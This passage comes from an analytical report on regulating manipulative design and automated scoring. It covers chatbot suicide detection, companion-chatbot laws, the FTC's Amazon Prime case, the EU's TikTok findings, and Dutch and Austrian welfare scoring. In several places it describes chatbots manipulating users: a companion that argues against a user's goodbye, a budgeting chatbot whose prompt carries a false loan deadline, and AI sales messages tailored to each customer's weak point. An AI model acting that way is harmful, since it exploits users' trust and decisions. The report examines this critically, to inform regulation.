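Companies reply that they never receive the documents. OpenAI uses an outside firm, Persona, which deletes the selfie or document within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. People who verify their age can also avoid having it predicted from their behaviour. These arrangements reduce the privacy risk but do not remove it. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed identity photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to contest an age decision. A digital certificate that confirms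 only that the holder is over 18, which the EU has been piloting, would reduce the risk further, but it would not protect vulnerable adults.

### Suicidal talk, breaks and romance

Detecting suicidal talk protects people of any age. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 1,350 people at risk and 9,985 others per million users, so only about 12% of the people flagged would be at risk.

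Those invented error rates would be acceptable for some responses and not for others. A message with a helpline number would do the 9,985 very little harm, and some of them may be glad of it. Calling their parents or the police could frighten them and teach people not to confide in anyone. A company might therefore show the helpline number at a low threshold, and involve a human reviewer before contacting anyone else.

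Detection is of little use without an adequate response. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in 2025, allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended the conversations or alerted his family. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT was responsible for his death. If the allegation is correct, a more accurate classifier would not have been enough, because the systems failed to act on messages they had already flagged.

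A break reminder is far easier to build because it needs only a clock, and an inspector can confirm that it appears. But it may achieve little if the chatbot's next message draws the user back. In the farewell experiment, one sentence delayed people who had already decided to leave, so a reminder should probably come with a rule that the chatbot may not argue against it.

Limits on romantic role play remove more of the attachment, but also something many adults want. ChatGPT restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play for accounts it estimates belong to minors. Replika removed its erotic role play for everyone in early 2023, and De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported reactions resembling grief. The users who depended most on the chatbot are likely to be the most distressed by such a change. A provider that has allowed attachments to form may therefore need to withdraw a feature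 gradually and offer support, as Character.AI partly did with its two-hour limit.

### Laws that prescribe the controls

Some newer laws require such controls directly. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a published protocol against suicidal content that includes referring users to crisis services. From July 2027 they must also report annually how many referrals they made. Someone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

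China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The draft is more intrusive than the Californian law, and its final wording may differ.

| Matter | California's SB 243 | China's draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal talk | Refer the user to crisis services | A human takes over and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
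| Breaks | Reminder every three hours for known minors | Reminder after two hours of continuous use, for everyone |
| Minors | Measures against sexually explicit material | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship |
| Leaving | No rule | The service must stop promptly when the user asks to leave |
| Dependence | No rule | Providers must assess it and intervene, and may not design for it |

The Chinese rule on leaving would cover the behaviour that De Freitas and colleagues measured. A tester could say goodbye to the chatbot 200 times and count the replies in which it tries to keep the user from leaving. The rule on dependence is much harder to apply because the provider has to assess each user's emotional state, which gives it a reason to keep intimate data. Under the duty to contact a guardian, each false alarm would also lead to a call to the user's family.

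California's rules on breaks and sexual material apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, so a company that avoids estimating ages may have few duties. Colorado's HB 26-1263, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closes this gap by requiring operators to estimate users' ages with commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods, according to Persona (2026). The law does not name a technology, and Persona's summary gives no maximum error rate. Under the law, minors will also be able to stop a chatbot from keeping their conversations to personalise its replies, which may weaken their attachment to it as well as protect their privacy.

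Compliance with these laws is easier to check than compliance with Article 5(1)(b), but companies can also comply more easily without making a product safe. A companion that shows a reminder every three hours and follows it with "before you go, I want to say one more thing" would comply with SB 243's rule on breaks. The European ban could cover that design, along with tactics nobody has thought to list, but only if an authority could prove all the ban's conditions, including likely significant harm.

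In Setzer's case, an investigator applying SB 243 would ask whether Character.AI had a suicide protocol and followed it, and could answer from the company's records. Under Article 5(1)(b), the investigator would have to show that the chatbot exploited his vulnerability as a 14-year-old and that this plausibly led to his death. The missing protocol would still help the investigator's case, because the European Commission expects providers to take measures against foreseeable harm, and a company would struggle to call a safeguard unreasonable when California law requires it.

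## Amazon Prime and TikTok: how regulators prove manipulative design

Regulators pursued manipulative design under other laws before anyone had the power to investigate a breach of Article 5 of the AI Act. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, spent four and a half years on how Amazon signed people up for Prime, its paid membership. The European Commission has been investigating TikTok under the Digital Services Act (DSA) since early 2024. Neither regulator had to show that a particular person suffered significant harm.

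### The screens that sold Prime

In 2023 Prime cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and Amazon collected about $25 billion a year in fees. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023), Amazon showed shoppers a page they could not skip before paying. A large orange button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it also started a free trial of Prime, which became a paid membership unless the customer cancelled. To decline, shoppers had to find a blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The monthly price was in small print at the bottom. Amazon enrolled people who clicked the button even if they then bought nothing.

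Another version of the checkout preselected the fastest delivery option, which came with a Prime trial. Neither that page nor the order total at the end included the price of Prime. Amazon dropped this version by October 2022, while the FTC was investigating.

Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks. Cancelling took at least six clicks on a computer, through four pages with 15 options, and it took eight on a phone. Amazon called the cancellation process Iliad. The "End Membership" button only led to more pages, and just one of the five buttons on the last page cancelled the membership immediately. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* cites leaked documents showing that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad.

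Some of those people may have changed their minds when Amazon reminded them of the benefits. Amazon had data that could help separate them from people who gave up or thought they had finished cancelling. It knew how many customers entered Iliad, kept their membership and then used no Prime service for 30 days. Someone who had decided that Prime was worth paying for would probably use it within a month. The figure is blacked out in the public complaint.

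### What Amazon's experiments revealed

The screens were public, so the FTC could use screenshots to prove the technique. It relied on internal documents to show that Amazon knew what the screens did. According to the complaint, Amazon's own designers and researchers spent years pushing for clearer pages.

In 2018 Amazon tested changes to its Prime offer page on a small group of American customers. The orange button read "Start your 30-day FREE trial", the link to decline read "No Thanks", and the price appeared outside the fine print. Sign-ups fell, and the Prime division ended the project. In June 2019 Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president, told the division to improve the page only "while not hurting signups". Amazon made similar changes for American customers in September 2020. Subscriptions fell again, and by December executives had decided to go back to the old design.

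These are allegations, and Amazon maintained that Prime's terms were clear. But most manipulation cases lack evidence like these tests, which estimate what customers would have done on a different page. The tests alone don't prove that everyone who joined only because of the old page did so by mistake, since some may have wanted Prime and would have missed a less insistent offer. Amazon's surveys add evidence of mistaken sign-ups. When the company asked people why they cancelled, one of the recorded answers was "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime". In September 2020 it also estimated how many members did not know they were members.

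Amazon's targets explain why it kept going back. It judged the Prime division by the number of subscribers and the design group partly by how many customer "frustrations" it removed. At a meeting in 2018, the main question was how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. An executive who never meant to deceive anyone could still reject every honest version of the page because each one reduced the number of subscribers.

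The FTC had trouble getting these records. It demanded information in March 2021 and accepted Amazon's proposal to search the files of eight employees, out of roughly 500 who might have had relevant material. A year later it had fewer than 9,000 documents. The FTC realised how much was missing when Business Insider published leaked documents. It also accused Amazon executives of labelling ordinary business discussions as privileged legal advice. When an employee raised the problem in a group email, a vice president replied that it was "not appropriate to have this conversation over email".

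### The settlement

American law on online subscriptions requires sellers to disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, to obtain informed consent, and to offer a simple way to stop the charges. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the first requirement by collecting billing details too early. He could decide this from the order of the screens, without determining what any customer had understood. He also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

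The jury trial began on 22 September 2025, and Amazon settled on the fourth day, without admitting wrongdoing, for $2.5 billion: a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimates that 35 million people were affected, so the refunds average about $43 each, a little less than three monthly payments. The settlement equals roughly a tenth of one year's Prime fees, so the money alone might not make such a design unprofitable.

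The court order also requires design changes. Amazon must show a clear button for declining Prime and may not label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping". It must disclose the price, the dates of the charges, whether the membership renews and how to cancel. The law firm ZwillGen adds that the sign-up button must name Prime, such as "Join Prime", and that customers must be able to cancel through the same medium they used to join. Amazon must report on its compliance after one year. According to Proskauer's *Beyond the Click to Cancel Rule*, the terms will affect Amazon's operations for a decade.

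The terms of the Amazon Prime order bind only Amazon. The FTC had written a general rule to make cancelling subscriptions easier, but an appeals court struck it down in July 2025. Other companies can still treat the order as a guide to what the FTC expects.

### Two European tests

In Europe, a court would judge Amazon's screens mainly under the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law that *Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation* (Pappalardo, 2025) compares with Article 5. The directive bans misleading practices that cause, or are likely to cause, the average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. It also bans aggressive practices that significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice and are likely to have the same result. The average consumer is a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person, and the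 European Commission uses the same standard for Article 5.

The main difference from Article 5 is that the directive doesn't require proof of significant harm. The budgeting chatbot's false deadline could breach the directive even if the customer repaid her loan on time. An authority might not even have to show an effect on the average consumer, because the directive always bans certain practices, including false claims that an offer is available only for a very limited time. However, the directive covers only businesses dealing with consumers, and Pappalardo notes that its penalties are lower than the AI Act's.

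Article 25 of the DSA separately bans online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not require significant harm either. But it applies only to platforms that publish their users' posts or listings, such as social networks and marketplaces, and only to practices that neither the directive nor the GDPR covers. It would not normally apply to a bank's own chatbot.

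The European Commission applied Article 25 in December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches. One breach concerned the blue tick, which suggested X had verified an account's owner, although anyone could buy the tick. The Commission could prove this by comparing what the tick implied with what X had checked.

### Why personalised messages strain the average

As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the average consumer test may be of little help with highly personalised AI messages. For example, a shop's AI might choose among ten sales messages, each of which changes the decisions of 60% of customers in a different tenth of the customer base and 2% of the rest. Sending one message to every customer would change 7.8% of their decisions (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2%), while sending each customer the message that suits them would change 60%. A judge who reads any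 one of the ten might correctly conclude that it would not sway an average person, but would miss that the shop sways most of its customers by choosing a message for each.

Under the directive, when a practice targets a particular group, a court can ask how an average member of that group would react. This helps if the group is recognisable, such as children, but it helps less if an algorithm selects people by a combination of habits that has no name. It would make more sense to treat the selection as the practice and ask whether a system that looks for each person's weak point is likely to change their decisions. To answer that, an authority would need the company's data on who received which message and what they did next.

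### Turning a vague ban into checkable rules

The order against Amazon contains instructions that a tester can check, which makes it more useful to a web designer than a general ban on manipulation. European law has also become more specific. Article 25 allows the European Commission to issue guidelines on specific practices and names three: making some choices more prominent than others, asking again after the user has decided, and making it harder to leave a service than to join it. The Consumer Rights Directive, another EU law, entitles customers to a refund if a seller charged them for an extra through a preselected box.

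| Rule | What a tester records | Prime before the changes, according to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving is as easy as joining | Clicks on each route | One or two to join, at least six to leave |
| Both choices are equally prominent | Size, colour and type of control | Orange button to join, blue link to decline |
| No preselected extras | State of the form when the page loads | Delivery with a Prime trial already selected |
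| Terms come before payment details | Order of the screens | Billing details first |
| Neutral wording | Text of the option to decline | "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping" |

A program can collect most of this. *Unveiling the Tricks* (Jieshan Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes UIGuard, a tool that detects dark patterns in screenshots of mobile apps. It combines image recognition, which finds buttons, colours and ticked boxes, with rules about wording. The test collection had 1,353 screens with dark patterns and 4,999 without. UIGuard found 77% of the dark patterns, and its precision was 82%, meaning that nearly one flag in five was wrong. That is accurate enough to choose apps for a human inspector, but not to fine anyone. Precision would also be lower in a market where dark patterns are rarer than in the test collection, in which about a fifth of the screens had one.

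A single screenshot also leaves out anything that depends on time or sequence. No one page of Iliad shows that cancelling takes six clicks, and a countdown looks the same whether or not the offer ends. Software that visits pages repeatedly can catch some of this. In 2019 Arunesh Mathur and colleagues crawled about 11,000 shopping sites, found 1,818 examples of dark patterns, and revisited pages to check whether offers changed after their countdowns expired. Their method relied on text, so it would have missed tricks that use only colour or layout.

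Companies can also follow such rules and still confuse people. A two-click cancellation would meet a limit on clicks even if half the customers closed the page after the first click, believing they had finished. Amazon's researchers found that some people left Iliad early because they made this mistake. An inspector also needs to know how many people start to cancel and fail, and only the company has that number.

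### TikTok and the duty to assess risks

Click counts are of little use against TikTok, because users don't have to click anything to keep watching. In a press release of 6 February 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, the European Commission named four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It argued that a constant supply of new videos puts people into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use.

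The Commission framed its case around risk assessment and mitigation, although these features sound like a matter for Article 25. IET's *EU accuses TikTok of addictive design that may breach digital rules* explains that the DSA does not ban addictive design outright. Very large platforms must, however, assess the risks their services create (Article 34) and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them (Article 35). The Commission therefore has to show that TikTok assessed the danger poorly or did too little about it, not that infinite scroll overrode a particular teenager's will.

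Much of the Commission's evidence came from TikTok's own risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to formal questions. The Commission also drew on published research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction. It concluded that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also found that the existing screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss and that the parental controls demanded time and skill from parents. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, adapt its recommendations and introduce effective breaks, including at night.

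Further preliminary findings followed in July, on the protection of minors, and on 6 November, on the "For You" feed. The November findings concern "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness or weight loss is shown more and more of them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) confirms that these findings rest on Articles 34 and 35. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. This makes it harder for the company to argue that they were unforeseeable.

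The Commission now wants TikTok to change how it ranks videos. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that TikTok should give more weight to preferences people state explicitly and stop relying on viewing time to choose videos. A better filter would not have the same effect, because the system would still be optimized for viewing time, which is what leads it to recommend upsetting videos. An inspector could check compliance in the code and settings that rank videos.

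TikTok called the Commission's February findings "categorically false" and the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate", and says users already have direct control over their feeds. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a final decision. A fine could reach 6% of annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, applies that cap to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. On that basis the maximum would be about $11 billion. Courts have not yet tested the Commission's reasoning, so for now the case is better evidence of how a regulator builds an argument than of whether the argument succeeds.

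### Keeping the records of an AI system

In both cases, the regulators learned most from records of what the company had measured and decided. AI companies produce similar records. Suppose the software firm behind the budgeting chatbot removes the false deadline from the system prompt for a week, loan applications drop by a third, and the firm restores the deadline. A filter could have flagged the deadline, but only the two versions of the prompt, the sales figures and the message ordering the reversal would show that the firm knew the deadline's effect and wanted it.

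A duty to keep such records and hand them over on request might therefore do more to prove manipulation than another filter on the chatbot's replies. It would have to cover rejected versions as well as released ones, because Amazon's rejected pages were the most revealing. It should also cover training rewards, which may be the only evidence if nobody wrote an incriminating email.

Amazon's researchers produced much of the evidence against their employer while trying to fix the problem. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to look, and companies may stop running tests and keeping records. The DSA addresses this by requiring large platforms to assess their risks, so a platform with no records of its risks is already in breach. Article 5 contains no such duty. Legislators could add one for chatbots that sell things, and reduce the penalty for companies that find a problem and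 correct it promptly.

Records can also take years to help customers. The FTC sent its first demand to Amazon in March 2021, Amazon simplified cancellation for at least some American customers in April 2023, and refunds came only after the settlement in 2025. A filter that blocks a false deadline protects the customer immediately, so a company needs both records and filters.

### A conversation has no fixed screen

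Proskauer observes that compliance now depends partly on the "shape and feel" of what appears on screen, and that companies can capture and audit this over time. Amazon showed different checkout pages to different customers, but there were few enough versions for the FTC to attach screenshots to its complaint. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, which may depend on the customer's balance, mood and earlier messages, so an inspector has no standard version to capture or button sizes to compare.

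The system prompt, the payment page and any cancel button outside the chat stay fixed, so a regulator can inspect them much as it could inspect Prime's pages. For the conversation itself, the regulator can require a particular result, such as a cancellation taking effect after one confirmation, and then test a sample. If testers make 300 requests and the chatbot follows the rule every time, they can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of similar conversations. That estimate may not hold for conversations unlike the tests. The testers' requests may be short and firm, while a customer who apologises, hesitates and mentions that she is lonely may receive a very different reply.

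## Welfare scoring in the Netherlands and Austria

A welfare score should be easier to inspect than a conversation, because it has fixed inputs and usually a fixed formula. Dutch and Austrian authorities built scoring systems to look for fraud and to decide how much help unemployed people should get. Courts and regulators examined these systems mainly under privacy law. All of them had ended before the AI Act's ban on social scoring took effect in February 2025, but their records can help show how the ban would apply to a similar system today.

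### SyRI and its 17 kinds of data

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) was a Dutch government system that linked databases to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. It gained a specific legal basis in 2014. The most detailed public account of it is the court judgment that ended it (The Hague District Court, 2020).

Municipalities, the tax administration, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate and two benefits agencies could supply data. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, said it was hard to think of personal data the list did not cover.

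Earlier projects had used data less closely related to welfare. In one that began in 2005, officials in 65 municipalities used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance. Unusually low consumption might suggest that someone lived elsewhere, but people do not expect their water use to affect their benefits.

A SyRI project had four main steps:

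1. A separate foundation combined the agencies' files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
2. Software awarded points for each risk indicator, with more points for less likely ones, and compared the total with a cut-off.
3. The foundation restored the identities of those above the cut-off and sent their data to analysts at the labour inspectorate.
4. The analysts decided which cases deserved investigation, and the minister issued a "risk report" on each.

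A risk report stayed in a register for up to two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it. The law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned. The report did not stop anyone's benefits, and an agency could not base a penalty on it alone.

The government kept the indicators secret so that people could not adapt their behaviour to them. It gave only a few examples, such as someone who rents several garages in one neighbourhood and registers multiple vehicles within a short time. It told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree and no self-learning software, but the court could not verify this.

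On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that the state had a pressing need to fight fraud and that risk profiles can be lawful. But it objected that nobody outside the government could check how SyRI selected people, so a person with a risk report could hardly defend themselves. There was also no independent check beforehand of whether a project needed all the data it combined.

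The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the system would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background, but it could not tell whether this had happened without seeing the model. It also declined to order the state to publish the model. The ruling therefore ended SyRI without establishing how many people the system had wrongly flagged. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case. Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

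### Childcare benefits and the tax administration's fraud list

The Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefits, used a risk model to choose which benefit applications its staff should check. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the administration €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

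The treatment that followed scoring in the Dutch case was much harsher than an extra check. The European Commission's guidelines give an example that closely resembles it. In the example, a tax authority scores parents on criteria such as low income and dual nationality, and sorts suspects into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence". In many cases it stops their benefit, demands back what it has paid, and refuses them the usual repayment arrangements. Many families end up deep in debt.

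In 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, criticised the tax administration for its disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The criticism was about how officials treated the families, and a more accurate model would not have addressed that problem. The wider scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

The same administration kept a fraud list called the *Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening*, or FSV. Staff used it to record and assess signs of possible fraud, drawing on data from the administration's own systems, other public authorities and third parties. The list held entries on more than 270,000 people, some of whom were refused a payment arrangement because they were on it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the AP found that the list had no legal basis and that the administration had not defined its purpose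 clearly enough. The AP fined the administration €3.7 million in 2022.

People on the list also had trouble getting redress. The Ministry of Finance refused one person compensation by letter, and it took a ruling by the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, to establish that a judge could review the refusal.

### Austria's score for job seekers

From 2016, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system called AMAS, which estimated the probability that a job seeker would be employed for a certain number of days within a certain period. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, lists the system's ten inputs: age group, sex, country group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, career history, the regional labour market and how long the AMS had been handling the case. AMAS did not take account of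 motivation, addiction, debts or housing.

AMAS sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances. The AMS intended to give the medium group the most support, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the low group could still use 90% to 95% of support measures, but not expensive specialist training.

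The head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, described the method as regression, a statistical technique that estimates from past cases how much each trait raises or lowers an outcome. The following example uses a common form, logistic regression, with invented weights and cut-offs.

| Trait | Invented weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value for everyone | +0.8 |
| Woman | −0.2 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.8 |
| Care duties | −0.3 |
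| Health impairment | −0.7 |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.3 |

The model adds up the weights that apply to a person to get a total, z, and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A probability of at least 70% puts someone in the high group, and one below 30% puts them in the low group.

Anna is 35, has completed an apprenticeship and looks after a small child. Her total is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.6, which gives a probability of 64.6%, so she is in the medium group. Without the care duties her total would be 0.9 and her probability 71.1%, which would put her in the high group.

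Josef is 54, left school without further training and has a health impairment. His total is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.7 = −0.7, which gives a probability of 33.2%, so he is also in the medium group. A woman with the same record would have a total of −0.9 and a probability of 28.9%, so she would be in the low group and lose access to the expensive training.

A negative weight can therefore help one person and hurt another. Anna's care duties move her into the group that gets the most support, while being a woman moves Josef's counterpart out of that group. An inspector could not tell from a weight's sign alone whether it led to worse treatment.

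The weights could also be statistically accurate and still be objectionable. If employers discriminate against women, a model trained on past hiring will correctly predict that women have lower chances of being hired. Defenders can argue that the AMS needs to know this to help women. That argument works for Anna but not for the woman in the low group, who would lose training partly because employers had treated other women unfairly.

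### Five years of litigation over AMAS

The AMS planned to make AMAS compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited its use from that date unless there was a suitable legal basis. The authority also feared that advisers with little time for each client would routinely accept the computed result. A federal court overturned the ban in December 2020.

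Three years later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside, although it agreed with the AMS about the legal basis. The relevant statute lists the types of data the AMS may process and describes its tasks clearly enough, so it did not have to mention a scoring model. The health data were acceptable because AMAS used only impairments that limit a person's ability to work. In light of a new EU judgment on credit scores, the lower court had to reconsider whether AMAS amounted to automated decision-making, which the GDPR restricts.

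On 1 September 2025 the federal court ruled for the AMS again. Advisers had to interview each job seeker before assessing their chances, and they could change the computed result. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and the AMS monitored how often they made them, according to PPC Land. The court found no indication that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite these rules.

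After the ban, but before it won in court, the AMS deleted everything connected with AMAS, which Kopf said had cost about €2.5 million. It does not plan to revive the project. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as supporting continued use of the tool, although the tool no longer exists. Because AMAS never became compulsory, there is no record of how advisers would have behaved after several years of daily use.

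### Which systems the ban would probably cover

Under point (c), what matters is whether an AI score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. For systems like these four, the elements might come out as follows:

| System | Is it AI? | Worse treatment | Unrelated or disproportionate? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Unknown, because the model was secret | Selection for investigation | Depends on which data a project used | Arguable |
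| Childcare benefits model | Yes, in the Commission's version | Benefits stopped, large debts | Both | Banned |
| FSV | Doubtful, as it was mainly a register | Refusal of payment arrangements | Probably disproportionate for unproven suspicions | Outside, unless AI did the assessing |
| AMAS | Arguable, as it was a regression | Exclusion from expensive training | Data mostly relevant; use of sex is contestable | Probably outside |

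The childcare model is the clearest case because the European Commission cites a very similar system as an example that meets both alternative conditions. Nationality has no evident connection with honesty, and a second nationality does not affect a Dutch citizen's entitlement. The consequences were also disproportionate to mistakes on a form.

SyRI is harder to classify because one project could have breached the ban while another, running on the same software, complied. In the Commission's example of banned welfare scoring, an agency estimates the likelihood of fraud from a spouse's nationality or ethnic origin, an internet connection, behaviour on social platforms or performance at work. But the Commission accepts that an agency may use lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit. That would probably allow an agency to compare the addresses of two people who claim to live apart. Using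 education or civic integration records to predict fraud would be much harder to defend.

SyRI's secrecy would be a problem under the AI Act because the provider and deployer must show during an inspection that the scoring is legitimate. According to the guidelines, this includes explaining how the system works and which data it uses from which sources. A ministry that refused to give this explanation, as the Dutch state did in court, would be withholding the evidence it needed for its own defence. However, the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree might help it, since a list of rules written entirely by officials would probably not be an AI system under the Act.

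The Commission's closest example to AMAS is a labour agency that scores unemployed people to decide who gets support. The Commission considers age and education relevant, but not marital status, chronic illness or addiction. AMAS left out addiction and limited its health data to impairments that affect work. The relevance of care duties is arguable, because they can restrict someone's working hours but also reveal something about their family. Poland abandoned a similar system after it was found unconstitutional.

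The other condition does not fit AMAS well, because being a woman or turning 50 is not behaviour, so treatment cannot be out of proportion to it in the way a penalty can be out of proportion to an unpaid bill. An authority would have to argue instead that the treatment was "unjustified", and the AMS could reply that it has a limited training budget and must choose somehow. The AMS could also cite Kopf's remark that one would now probably use AI instead of regression to argue that the Act did not apply. That argument is disputable, because a regression learns its weights from data, unlike a list of rules written by officials.

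### A register of inputs and their purposes

To defend a score under these rules, an agency needs to know where each input came from. An input register is a list of every field a model uses, with its source, the purpose for which someone originally collected it, and the legal basis for using it again. For a benefits agency that wants to detect fraud, part of the register might look like this:

| Input | Source and original purpose | What software can do | What a person must decide |
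|---|---|---|---|
| Declared income | Benefit application | Allow it | Whether an error suggests fraud |
| Registered address | Municipal records, to record residence | Allow it if a law permits the transfer | Whether a mismatch has an innocent explanation |
| Water consumption | Water company, for billing | Block it | Whether any law should permit this use |
| "Reliability" rating | Another model, purpose not recorded | Block it until someone lists that model's inputs | Whether the rating measures anything relevant |

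A program can block any model that contains an unregistered field from running. The register then proves which data went into a score, but only if it also covers derived fields such as the reliability rating. Otherwise, an agency could ban nationality as an input and still use it indirectly through another model's output.

The register cannot show that an input is relevant, but law can settle part of that question in advance. In Austria, JUSLINE's *§ 25 AMSG Datenverarbeitung* reproduces the statute that lists the data the AMS may process and limits processing to what its legal tasks require. The Dutch law failed in court even though it also contained an exhaustive list. The Austrian list served one agency with a defined task, whereas the Dutch list let many agencies pool almost everything they knew about people and feed it to a secret model.

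### Access tied to a purpose

Purpose limitation, a data protection rule, can also work as an access control. Each request to a database includes a code for its purpose. The database compares the code with the permitted uses of each field, releases only the matching fields and records who made the request. An official checking a parent's childcare hours could then see the invoices but not the parent's second nationality.

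How strict the control is depends on how narrowly its codes are defined. The Hague District Court accepted that the SyRI law stated its purpose specifically enough, but objected to its combination with so much data and no independent check. A single code for "preventing fraud" could have given access to all 17 categories of data. A narrower code, such as "checking whether two recipients share a home", would give access to addresses and household records but not debts or education. Nobody could have written a meaningful code for the FSV, because its purpose was not properly defined.

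Access logs record which data left a database and what reason the official gave, but not whether the reason was true. They also don't cover what happens to the data after someone copies it into a spreadsheet. Having each agency check only its own files doesn't help much either. In SyRI, every participating agency had to decide whether its contribution was necessary, but no independent body assessed what the combined files would reveal about a person. A useful log would therefore record which files were combined as well as each transfer.

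SyRI had several technical protections. The foundation replaced names with codes before the automated comparison, and it had to destroy its files within four weeks of passing on the results. Such measures limit leaks and snooping by staff, but they do not make it fairer to select a particular person, so the court could acknowledge them and still strike down the law.

### Removing nationality and looking for proxies

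An agency can test whether a model depends on a trait by removing that trait, retraining the model and scoring the same people again. The scores often change less than expected because other inputs, called proxies, carry much of the same information. For example, a postcode or the language of someone's letters may partly stand in for nationality.

Suppose a benefits agency can inspect 700 of 10,000 recipients, of whom 2,000 are foreign nationals. It tests three versions of its model:

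| Version | Foreign nationals selected | Dutch nationals selected |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 300 of 2,000 (15%) | 400 of 8,000 (5%) |
| Without nationality | 240 of 2,000 (12%) | 460 of 8,000 (5.8%) |
| Without nationality, postcode and language | 150 of 2,000 (7.5%) | 550 of 8,000 (6.9%) |

Removing nationality narrows the gap from 10 percentage points to about 6, and most of the rest disappears only when the agency removes the proxies too. The agency can also look for proxies by training a separate model to predict nationality from the other inputs. If the predictions are accurate, those inputs still contain information about nationality.

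These tests prove that the selection depends on certain inputs, but not that a remaining gap is unjustified, since the groups may differ in something relevant, such as how often their income changes. The agency also has to keep nationality data to test whether nationality influences the selection. It can store the data separately and allow access only for testing, though this may not reassure people who have been on a fraud list.

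The choice of where to use a model can also act as a proxy. Because the state used SyRI only in problem districts, removing the postcode from the model would not have protected the people who lived there. Suppose 2% of households in each of two districts commit fraud, and officials inspect 1,000 households in the first district and 100 in the second. On average, they will find 20 cases in the first and 2 in the second. A model trained on those case files will rate the first district as riskier. Inspecting a random sample of people everywhere would expose the error and show how much fraud the model misses.

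### Logs that connect the score to the treatment

The ban applies only if the score leads to worse treatment, so an agency needs a record of what happened after each score. A treatment log would hold the date, the model version, the inputs, the score, the official who saw it, the decision and the reasons. For the childcare benefits model, such a log could have shown how many people lost their benefit after a high score, for how long, and how many of them turned out to be entitled to it.

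The order of events does not prove that the score changed the outcome. The AMS monitored how often its advisers changed a result, but a low rate could mean either that advisers accept the computer's result without thinking or that the result is usually right.

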